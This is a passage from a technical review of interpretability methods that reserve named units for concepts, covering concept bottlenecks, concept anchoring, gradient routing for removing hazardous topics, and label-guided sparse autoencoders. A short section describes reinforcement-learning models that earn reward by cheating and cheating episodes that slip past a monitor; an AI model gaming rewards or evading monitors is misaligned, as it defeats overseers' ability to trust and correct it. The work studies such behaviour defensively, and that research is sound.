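The new term trains f to use as much as it can from the true concepts, and r to supply what they lack. The test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Before any corrections, a hybrid with 500 extra units was 73.3 per cent accurate, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without extra units. Correcting concepts now raised the hybrid's accuracy.

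Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of them with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the third loss shared 2.0. This is good evidence that the hybrid used the named concepts in much the same way as the independent model. It is weaker evidence of how much the hybrid depended on them, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy must come mostly from information that the 22 concept labels do not contain.

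Another remedy is to penalise use of the unnamed route directly. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes such a penalty, which lets a designer choose how much accuracy to give up for predictions that rest on the concepts.

### A vector for each concept

A concept embedding model gives each concept several dimensions. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". It uses both to estimate the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, then mixes them:

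ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end. If pᵢ is 0.1, nine tenths of the mixture comes from the "absent" vector. A user who knows that the concept is present can set pᵢ to 1, which replaces the mixture with cᵢ⁺. To prepare the network for this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each pᵢ a 0.25 probability of being replaced with its true value during training.

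In 2022 experiments, this design recovered the accuracy that narrow bottlenecks lost. On a CelebA task with 256 classes and only six concepts, its accuracy was about 5 points higher than that of a network trained without concepts. Correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy further, and a few wrong corrections reduced accuracy less than they did in models with one number per concept.

Using vectors ties a concept's name less closely to what the label predictor f receives. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so two birds with pᵢ = 1 for "white wings" can send different vectors to f. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for that concept, birds with and without white wings formed separate clusters, but within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together, so the vectors also carried information about species. Setting pᵢ by hand leaves that information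 in place, which probably explains why a wrong correction does little harm. A user who reads only the probabilities sees only part of what determines the label, and two inputs with identical probabilities can get different labels. If f received only one number per concept, inputs with identical concept values would always get the same label.

### Concepts supplied by other models

Language and vision-language models can supply both the concept list and its labels, which makes very long lists affordable. Such lists can raise accuracy even if the concepts aren't meaningful, as noted earlier, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an image encoder outputs d features φ(x), an ordinary linear classifier computes Wφ(x), and a linear concept layer computes W_Cφ(x). If there are at least d concepts, then for almost any W_C, even a random one, some label predictor W_F satisfies

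W_F W_C = W

The bottleneck then matches the ordinary classifier exactly, whatever its units are named. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits each prediction to about five concepts when comparing methods.

In one method, a language model writes concepts for each class, and an object detector marks which of them appear in each training image. The network learns to describe images and class names as vectors over the same list of concepts. To score a class, it multiplies an image's vector and a class's vector entry by entry and adds up the five largest products. The method's average accuracy on four image collections was 71.1 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for the best earlier method, though the earlier method did slightly better on birds.

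With a larger version of CLIP as the encoder, the model reached 81.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with 83.9 per cent for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The gap was wider on birds, at 75.0 against 84.5 per cent. It grew further when Shi and colleagues used a general list of 15,000 concepts and no bird training data, with the model at 36.3 per cent and CLIP at 62.3. They suggest that the general list lacked the details that distinguish bird species.

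The researchers tested interventions by raising the units of concepts marked as present in each test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on birds. When they shuffled the pairing of concepts and units, accuracy fell to 81.1 and 53.5 per cent, so the gain depended on raising the right units. The test may be flawed, however, because the detector searched the training images only for concepts listed under each image's true class. If the researchers marked the test images in the same way, the interventions also gave the model information about the true class, and the shuffled control would not reveal this.

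### Narrow units or richer ones

The table compares one number per concept with a vector per concept on the robot task, for both the complete concept list and the longer list that lacked "pointed feet". The ordinary network's accuracy was 88 per cent.

| Model | Complete list (%) | Complete list, all corrected (%) | Incomplete list (%) | Incomplete list, all corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per concept | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
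| A vector per concept | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |

With a complete concept list, the vector model and the narrow model were about equally accurate before corrections, and the narrow model was easier to read and more accurate afterwards. With the incomplete list, the vector model was 8 points more accurate before corrections and 2 points more accurate after. A designer who trusts the list and expects users to make corrections has good reason to keep the units narrow. If the list has gaps and the model will mostly run unattended, vectors are the better choice, provided nobody treats the concept probabilities as a full explanation of the prediction.

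Richer units did not fully make up for the missing concept either. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the concept vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet, and it distinguished pointed feet from flat ones with 99 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained only on familiar feet could not reliably use.

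## Reserving a direction for a concept during training

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts that covers the whole task, and labels for every concept. To monitor or remove just one concept, it may be enough to choose a direction for it before training, make the network use that direction, and leave the rest of the latent space free. Sparse Concept Anchoring does this by adding terms to the loss that pull examples of the concept towards the chosen direction. Gradient routing instead limits which parts of the network each training example can change.

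### Pulling examples towards an anchor

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, developed the anchoring method on small autoencoders that compress and reconstruct colours. An encoder turns a colour into an activation vector z, and the network divides z by its length before decoding it:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every activation therefore lies on a sphere of radius 1, and only its direction carries information. The dot product of two activations is the cosine of the angle between them.

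Training minimises the reconstruction error plus several other terms. A separation term keeps activations from bunching together. It averages the following quantity over all pairs in a batch:

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

Because of the high power, the term mostly affects near-duplicates. It is 0.37 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99, but less than 0.00003 for a cosine of 0.9.

The anchor term applies only to examples with a label for the concept:

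1 − ẑ · v

Here v is the direction reserved for the concept. For red it was the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0). The term is zero only when ẑ equals v, where every other coordinate is zero. On a sphere, pulling red towards its anchor therefore also pulls its other coordinates towards zero.

Some concepts need more than one axis. Hues form a circle, running from red through green and blue back to red, and a single axis cannot represent a circle. For such concepts, the method reserves a set of axes and penalises the squares of all the coordinates outside that set.

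Two further terms push activations away from chosen directions. The first, max(0, ẑ · v), penalises any activation within 90 degrees of a direction v, and the second penalises the squared coordinates on the reserved axes. Both apply to every sample, so they need no labels. Since pushing everything off an axis conflicts with pulling red onto it, the weights of the terms change during training. The push away from the axis starts strong and falls to nearly zero by step 750 of 1,500, while the pull on red becomes dominant around step 200. Fraser and Wielopolski found no good fixed weights for any of their experiments, and they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the latent space develop.

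### How many labels red needed

The researchers deliberately made the labels scarce and noisy. A colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b, each between 0 and 1, received the label "red" with probability

0.08 [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

A pure red sample had an 8 per cent chance of receiving the label, and an orange with RGB values (1, 0.5, 0) had a 0.8 per cent chance, so most reds had no label and a few oranges did. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples carried the label, or about 0.09 per cent.

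That percentage understates how much labelling the method used. The samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times, and pure red received its label about 15 times. The same passage seldom appears that often in a language model's training data, and an abstract concept takes many more forms than red does.

### Suppressing red and deleting its axis

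Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red from a trained model. Suppression leaves the weights alone and subtracts the red component from each activation as the model runs:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

Deletion, which they call weight ablation, permanently zeroes the encoder weights that produce the first coordinate and the decoder weights that take it as input.

They compared models trained with attraction only, which they call anchored, with models also trained with the repulsive terms, which they call isolated. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for several colours. Before the interventions, every error was 0.00.

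| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, deletion | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They had predicted an error of 0.25 for suppressed red, assuming that a decoder deprived of its input would output a middle grey:

[(1 − 0.5)² + 0.5² + 0.5²] / 3 = 0.25

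The actual output was a dark grey, so 0.28 is close to 0.25 partly by luck. The evidence for selectivity is stronger, because the error for each colour closely followed the square of its similarity to red (R² = 0.99). Orange got somewhat worse, and colours unlike red did not change.

Deleting the axis of the same model damaged cyan as much as red, and R² fell to 0.37. The anchor had placed red at one end of the first axis, but nothing had kept cyan away from the other end. If red is at (0.98, 0.2, 0, 0) and cyan is at (−0.98, 0.2, 0, 0), deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.2, 0, 0) for both. The network then rescales this vector to length 1, so the decoder receives (0, 1, 0, 0) for both colours and cannot tell them apart.

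Suppression leaves cyan unchanged because the full formula, given in the paper's appendix, acts only when ẑ · v is positive, which is red's side of the sphere. Suppression also comes after the rescaling, so it doesn't magnify the small coordinates that remain. It therefore works as long as no unrelated concept lies on red's side of the axis. Deletion removes both ends of the axis, so it is safe only if no other concept uses that axis.

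The isolated models met that requirement. Their training pushed all samples away from the first axis and from the direction opposite red, then pulled red into the cleared space. Deletion now left cyan intact, and R², this time measured against the cube of similarity, was 0.98. The error for red was 0.34, close to the one third that the researchers expected if the model output a random colour for red. But a plain black output would also give exactly one third, so the match only weakly supports their explanation.

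These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design, chosen partly for selectivity. Across all runs, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression in the anchored models and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion in the isolated ones. Suppression was dependable, but the success of deletion varied with the random starting weights, so anyone who relies on deletion would have to test each trained model.

The method also worked for a concept with two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two of four axes and then deleted both. The model lost hue but kept brightness. Errors rose by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan and 0.16 for lime, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

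Red's activations had nearly all their length along the deleted axis, so they may now be unusually short before rescaling. An attacker who examined the encoder could use this to work out what the developers removed. The researchers mention this risk but have not tested whether the attack works.

The larger uncertainty is whether anchoring works in a language model, where one passage expresses many concepts at once. If an activation represents two concepts anchored at right angles, its cosine cannot exceed 0.71 with both. For ten such concepts the limit is 0.32, so the anchor terms would compete. Fraser and Wielopolski expect training to become harder as anchors are added, and suggest that reserving subspaces instead of single directions may help. In a later post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, they add that a transformer might bypass an anchor through its residual connections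 or by attending to other tokens that express the concept.

### Controlling where each example is learned

Gradient routing leaves the loss alone and changes how the network learns from it. In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find each weight's gradient, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. For a layer's activation vector a and a mask m with one entry per dimension, the layer passes on

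m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect the network's output. In the backward pass, the mask multiplies the gradient for dimension i by mᵢ. If m is 1 for dimension 0 and 0 for the rest, the example can change earlier weights only through their effect on dimension 0.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on an autoencoder that encodes images of handwritten digits as 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a second decoder on the last 16 numbers alone, without letting this training change the encoder. The second decoder's average pixel error was 0.08 for digits 5–9 and 0.32 for digits 0–4. It reconstructed digits 0–4 as almost the same image every time.

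Routing alone could not achieve this. The researchers also penalised large values in the encoding and correlations between its halves. When they removed both penalties and gave each group of digits its own main decoder, the last 16 numbers encoded both groups about equally well, with errors of 0.09 and 0.08. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 could encode 0 to 4 just as well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Controlling which examples train a dimension therefore doesn't control everything it encodes. The method also split a classifier of 100 kinds of photograph into two halves, but this made it significantly less accurate.

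### One dimension for California

In the same paper, Cloud and colleagues tried to tie one dimension of a language model to a concept chosen in advance. They trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except dimension 0.

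To see what dimension 0 had come to represent, the researchers ranked the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how closely their output vectors lined up with it. A transformer has one output vector for each token, and it scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. "California" ranked first, followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. The researchers had routed none of these other tokens.

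They then steered the model by adding −30 to dimension 0 after layer 10. The number is negative because "California" happened to end up at the negative end of the axis. Routing had fixed the axis but not its sign, whereas an anchor fixes both. Four of the five steered samples mentioned California and none of the five unsteered ones did, but much of the text in both sets was incoherent.

Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related tokens absorption. They propose that routing a few examples creates units useful for a wider topic, and that the model then uses these units on related, unrouted examples. This would reduce the error on those examples and weaken the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere.

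Absorption helps remove a broad topic because the labels need not cover all of it, but it can also make a named dimension less specific. The 300 tokens best aligned with dimension 0 include "Sacramento" and "almonds", but also "China", "Harvard" and "villain". "Places, especially American states" might be a better name for the axis than "California". The researchers didn't score the axis's purity or test whether the model could still write about California without it. The experiment shows that routing can place a concept on a chosen axis strongly enough to steer the model, but the axis only loosely matches its name.

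### From single dimensions to removable modules

Later work has mostly reserved larger groups of units, so that deleting them would remove a whole capability. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by 1.94 on general text. As with cyan, this was probably because nothing had stopped the model from using the reserved units for other purposes.

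The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on two virology examples. The loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. The virology loss was 0.17 higher even when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

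Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, added a step that isolates the reserved units. When training on text confidently labelled as unrelated to the target topic, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the model learned to work without them. On text about the target topic, they updated only the reserved weights, and on text with no confident label, they updated the whole network. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer.

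To test the removal, they retrained the model on biology until it did as well as a model with nothing removed. This took 350 steps, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each topic its own small module beside the main MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

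h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0 to switch a module on or off. Text on a topic always updates that topic's module. It also updates the shared parts of the network with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. General text trains the shared parts mostly with the modules off.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, the model performed much like one trained without that topic's data. Gradually raising the module's m from 0 to 1 restored the capability to its normal level without changing performance on general text, so m roughly controls how strong the capability is. But each module had about 49 million parameters, and the method does not give a meaning to any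 single dimension inside it.

Two papers from October 2026 apply the idea to other parts of the training process. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge that a model already has into new, removable experts, the subnetworks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between for each token. Training on hazardous text updates only the new experts, training on general text updates only the original ones, and both update the router that chooses between them. During training on general text, the router gives the new experts a score of minus infinity, so it never selects them.

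*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may find ways to earn them without doing the task. The method uses a monitor to detect this behaviour and a removable adapter (a small set of added weights) to contain it.

### Label noise, cost and scale

No experiment has compared anchoring and gradient routing on the same task, so the table only sets out what researchers have tested with each.

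| Work | What it reserves | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Wielopolski | An axis or a few axes | Autoencoder with 5 latent dimensions | Longer training and hand-tuned schedules |
| Cloud and colleagues | One residual-stream dimension, or 80 MLP units per layer | 303 million parameters for the single dimension, 0.7 billion for the units | Worse performance on other text |
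| Shilov and colleagues | An attention head and 64 MLP units per layer | 254 million parameters | About 5 per cent of training compute |
| Roland and colleagues | A small module per topic in each layer | 5 billion parameters | Up to 10 per cent more active MLP parameters |

Missing labels affect the two methods differently. In anchoring, an unlabelled red is not pulled towards its anchor, but the model can still place it near the labelled reds because the colours are similar. In gradient routing, an unlabelled example can update the whole network, so the network may store the concept outside its reserved place. The method relies on absorption to limit this.

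The evidence for absorption is fairly good for ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter bilingual model and routed Spanish to reserved weights, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters. They also found that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

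Roland and colleagues removed half the labels in their experiment with an 800-million-parameter model. They measured performance on the deleted topics as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss, so a lower figure means better removal. This share was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for data filtering, which leaves out the labelled texts but trains on the unlabelled ones. With complete labels, the two methods were about equal.

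Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, episodes of cheating that the monitor misses earn a high reward and update both the removable adapter and the part of the model that is kept. Removing the adapter can fail to remove the cheating, and it can take away skills the model needs for the real task. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, the updates did not separate strongly between the two parts, unlike in Shilov and colleagues' language experiments. Absorption may therefore depend on the kind of data and training.

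Anchoring adds little computation to each step, but its colour models needed many more samples than expected for such a simple task. The isolated version also needed ten hand-set pairs of steps and weights for its concept terms. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* predicts a modest overhead in larger models, but this has not been tested. Gradient routing has clearer drawbacks. When Cloud and colleagues applied it to children's stories, performance on unrelated stories fell in proportion to the amount of text they routed. They suspect that routing many concepts to separate places in a simple way would raise the training loss considerably. Roland and colleagues avoided most of this degradation with up to 20 topics by adding a module for each. One training run then produced a model whose modules they could switch on and off, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each combination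 of topics.

Gradient routing has been tested on much larger models, but mainly to remove broad topics from modules with many dimensions. The largest test for a single named dimension is the California experiment. Methods that add named slots to a model after training avoid retraining it, but they have to work with a latent space that is already organised.

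## Adding named slots to a trained language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained on a finished language or image model without changing that model's weights, but researchers normally name its entries only after training it. For example, *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained an SAE on the features of an image model, then had GPT-4o describe each entry from the images that activated it most. This only works for concepts that have an entry in the SAE. Several newer methods therefore reserve entries for chosen concepts and use labels to train them.

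### Why a wanted concept may have no entry

Unsupervised SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activations, and neither depends on which concepts people have words for. Suppose a layer represents "French" and "poem" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for a French poem is their sum. An SAE could use one entry for each direction, both with the value 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single entry for "French poem", with a decoder direction halfway between the two. If decoder directions have length 1, as is usual, this entry needs a value of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

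If French appears only in poems and contracts, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with enough entries may learn "French poem" and "French contract" but never "French". A single "French poem" entry and separate entries for "French" and "poem" can both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss is lower for the single entry because the sparsity penalty increases with the number of active entries.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) found that SAEs trained on large vision-language models often lacked the concepts users wanted. Most of the units were also hard to interpret, of little use for steering, or both. SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different entries. Fereidouni and colleagues found that unsupervised SAEs usually separate concepts better than a model's own units. This makes the SAEs useful, but it doesn't guarantee an entry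 for any particular concept.

### One slot per concept beside a free bank

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) splits the SAE's code z into two parts. One part, z_c, has a slot for each named concept. The other is a much larger free bank of unnamed entries, which acts as a residual channel. The language model stays frozen.

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary SAE training, which minimises L_SAE, the reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty given earlier. The second stage keeps this loss and adds three more. In outline, for an example with concept label r and correct answer a, they are

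L_bind = −log [exp(z_r) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)], where s runs over the slots

L_decor = Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)², where i runs over the slots and j over the free bank

L_answer = −log p(a | z_c)

and the total is

L_SAE + λ₁L_bind + λ₂L_decor + λ₃L_answer

The binding loss is low when the labelled concept's slot is much more active than the other slots. The decorrelation loss discourages the free bank from copying the slots' contents. The answer loss trains a small extra predictor to predict the language model's correct answer from the slots alone. This makes the slots useful for the task, but it also encourages them to encode more than the concept, because knowing that a question asks for someone's university doesn't determine which university it is.

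### Questions about invented people

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained GPT-2 to memorise biographies of these people and answer questions about them, then froze its weights and trained the SAE on its activations.

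The six concepts were the six relations a question could ask about. The "birth city" slot therefore indicates that a question asks for a birth city, not which city it is. Each relation had two question templates for training, such as "When was [name] born?", and two held out for testing, such as "What is [name]'s birth date?"

Slot accuracy is how often the most active slot is the right one. At layer 6, it was 1.00 for questions with familiar wording and 0.912 for the held-out templates. At layer 0 it was only 0.238, not far above the 0.167 expected by chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to early layers representing mostly local information about individual tokens rather than the meaning of the whole question. This suggests that labels can't tie a slot to a concept that the layer has not yet computed.

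Other results are less impressive. The slots' average MIG was 0.173 out of 1, although a standard SAE scored 0.000. MIG measures how much each slot's value reveals by itself, while slot accuracy requires only that the right slot be the largest. Yang and colleagues report that a standard SAE spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of entries, compared with about one in AlignSAE. But for AlignSAE, their formula counts only the six slots, so the result could not exceed six and would miss any copies of a concept in the free bank.

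### Swapping one relation for another

To test whether the slots can control the model, Yang and colleagues asked about one relation and tried to make GPT-2 answer about another. If vⱼ is the decoder's direction for slot j, they changed the activation to

h′ = h + αvⱼ

where α is the strength of the intervention. A swap succeeded only if the model gave the same person's correct value for the new relation. For example, they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and activated the "major" slot, and the model answered "Dance", which was his major.

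At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54 per cent of the time at strength 1, 85 per cent at strength 2 and 23 per cent at strength 10. At layer 0, the success rate was 4 per cent.

The paper reports its main result as 94.8 per cent in the abstract and parts of the appendix but as 84.7 per cent in the tables, and does not explain the difference. The lower figure has better support because the error analysis lists 154 failures at strength 2 and the tests used 1,000 examples, which implies a success rate of about 85 per cent.

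The slot selects the kind of answer, and later layers must still find the fact about that person. Of the 154 wrong answers, 116 were still of the right kind, such as a major when the target was a major. Together with the correct answers, these bring the share of the right kind to about 96 per cent. At strength 10 the share was still 87 per cent, even though few of the answers were correct. In one case the model answered "Geography" when the person's major was physical therapy. Setting the strength very high probably obscures the information about who the person is.

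The intervention adds a direction to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Replacing it would pass the reconstruction error on to the rest of the model. That error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0, though part of the difference may reflect larger activations in the later layer.

The evidence on side effects is weak. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated the coherence of text that GPT-2 wrote with and without steering. The average score was 1.0 out of 5 without steering and 1.1 with it. Since 1 was the lowest possible score, the test could not have detected a loss of coherence.

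### What each loss contributes

Yang and colleagues removed the three added losses one at a time. The table shows slot accuracy on the held-out templates and the best swap success across the strengths they tried.

| Training | Slot accuracy | Swap success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
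| No answer loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without the binding loss, slot accuracy fell to chance and swaps almost never worked. This is unsurprising, since little else tied the slots to their names.

Without decorrelation, the slots still identified the relation in 69 per cent of questions, but steering with them failed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage between the slots and the free bank. A likely mechanism is that the binding loss trains only the encoder, which reads the activation, whereas a swap uses the decoder's directions. The decoder learns those directions from reconstruction. If the free bank already contains the relation, the decoder can reconstruct the activation without using the slot, so the slot identifies the relation accurately but its decoder direction is not useful for steering.

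Removing the answer loss had nearly the opposite effect. Slot accuracy fell to chance, yet 72 per cent of swaps succeeded at a strength of 100. Slot accuracy tests the encoder and swaps test the decoder, so the decoder can write a concept through a slot even when the encoder cannot read that concept into it. It is less clear why slot accuracy fell so far when the binding loss was still in place.

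Skipping the unsupervised first stage of training hardly changed slot accuracy, which was 0.970 without that stage and 0.954 with it. But skipping it raised the reconstruction error by 61 per cent, made the sparsity loss about 13 times higher, and left the free entries much more correlated with one another. Unsupervised pretraining therefore mainly improves the free bank.

### Questions with two steps

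Steering was much less effective when an answer depended on two relations. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The questions drew on 20 possible relations, and the prompt supplied the relevant facts. The model had to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The slots identified the right relation at both steps with 100 per cent accuracy, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86 per cent of the time.

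A standard SAE with the same architecture scored about 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. It has no designated slot, however, so its score depends on how the experimenter chooses which entry to steer.

They also trained a linear probe that identified the relation with almost 100 per cent accuracy. To swap relations, they subtracted the probe's weights for the old relation from the activation and added its weights for the new one:

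h′ = h − αw_old + αw_new

This also worked less often than AlignSAE. The probe is another example of a concept that can be read from the activations but whose direction gives little control over the output. In absolute terms, AlignSAE is an example too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second answer depends on information the model gathers from many earlier tokens, so changing one activation in one layer can't redirect the whole computation.

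Neither comparison shows that slots are the best way to control a model. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on many concepts, found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs. In the biography experiment, the simplest baseline would be to ask the model the other question.

### Guiding an SAE with one extra loss

The SAE trained with concept labels in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, called G-SAE, uses a simpler method on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. It assigns one entry to each of m labelled concepts, limits entries to values between 0 and 1, and minimises

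‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² − (1/m) Σᵢ [yᵢ log zᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − zᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if concept i is present and 0 if absent. The second term treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no decision, so several slots can be active at once. AlignSAE's binding loss makes the slots compete, which suits questions about exactly one relation but would work less well for ordinary text.

The researchers tested 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. For every concept, the most accurate single entry was the one they had assigned to it. An unsupervised SAE needed 41 entries on average to match that entry's accuracy, and more than 750 for a few concepts, including usernames.

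G-SAE has no loss that keeps copies of a concept out of its other entries, and copies remain. The entry assigned to toxicity was 78 per cent accurate, and with that entry removed, the best remaining one was still 71 per cent accurate by the paper's formula. The researchers also saw slight activity in the entries of related concepts and suggest adding a decorrelation loss in future work.

Even so, G-SAE could steer the model, whereas AlignSAE without decorrelation could not. This may be because G-SAE's task, shifting a text's style, is easier than AlignSAE's, which is producing one exact fact about one person. Each steering success rate in the table is the average of a score for the concept and a score for the quality of the language.

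| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespearean | Both | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Steering vector from labelled data (DiffVec) | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unsupervised SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE did clearly better than the steering vector on Shakespearean style and private information, but it was almost equal on toxicity and tied when the two concepts were combined. The labels may therefore account for much of the benefit on some tasks. G-SAE also has the advantage of using the same entry to detect a concept and to steer it.

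Labels can also improve an SAE that has already finished training. On all three datasets, guiding an existing SAE with labels gave higher monosemanticity scores but worse reconstruction than guiding one from the start. For private information, the score was 0.33 instead of 0.24, and the reconstruction error was 0.008 instead of 0.002.

### Methods from 2026

Newer methods differ mainly in how much of the SAE they name. Kulkarni starts with a trained SAE, removes the units least useful for interpretation and steering, and adds a small concept bottleneck for concepts the user chooses. Across vision-language models and image generators, this method improved the paper's interpretability measure by 32.1 per cent and its steering measure by 14.5 per cent. The free bank comes from the existing SAE, so it doesn't need to be trained from scratch.

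*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) drops the encoder during training. The labels determine which concepts are active, and the method learns a vector for each concept. An input's representation is the sum of the vectors for its active concepts, so new combinations of known concepts are easy to form. The method needs no sparsity penalty, because the labels already fix which entries are zero. A decoder alone can only add concepts to activations, so reading them from new inputs also requires an encoder or a probe.

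*VASAE* (Zhang, 2026) names an SAE's directions by anchoring them to the model's vocabulary. A single token is usually a narrower name than a phrase such as "birth city" or "formal tone".

### Whether the model already had these slots

Yang and colleagues caution that AlignSAE's one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from supervision, and that the model's own activations are not necessarily organised this way. With the rotated coins, for example, an encoder trained on labels could learn a slot that represents only the first coin, even though no unit in the original layer does.

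Successful swaps are stronger evidence than slot accuracy, because later layers must respond correctly to the added direction. But they show only that adding the direction can change the answer. GPT-2 might normally represent "birth city" along several directions, any of which would be enough. Removing the slot's direction would test this. If the model can still answer questions about birth cities, it must have another way of representing the relation.

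Yang and colleagues also tracked the slots while GPT-2 learned the two-step task. Slot accuracy for the first relation rose from 38.4 per cent at epoch 10 to 100 per cent by epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy on new questions jumped only later. They interpret this as the model organising its concepts before it can use them reliably. The result suggests that the slots depend on something that changes inside the model, but it would also occur if the relation became easier for a supervised encoder to read without ever having its own single direction.

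For monitoring or steering, a slot can be useful even if the model has no matching unit, provided the slot keeps working on new inputs. Evidence that slots do so is still limited. GPT-2 was trained on a few question templates, which probably made the relations unusually easy to separate. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more varied questions, such as one asking for "the calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival", but GPT-2 often couldn't answer them. They left these questions out of the main experiments so that failures would reflect problems with the slots rather than GPT-2's weakness.

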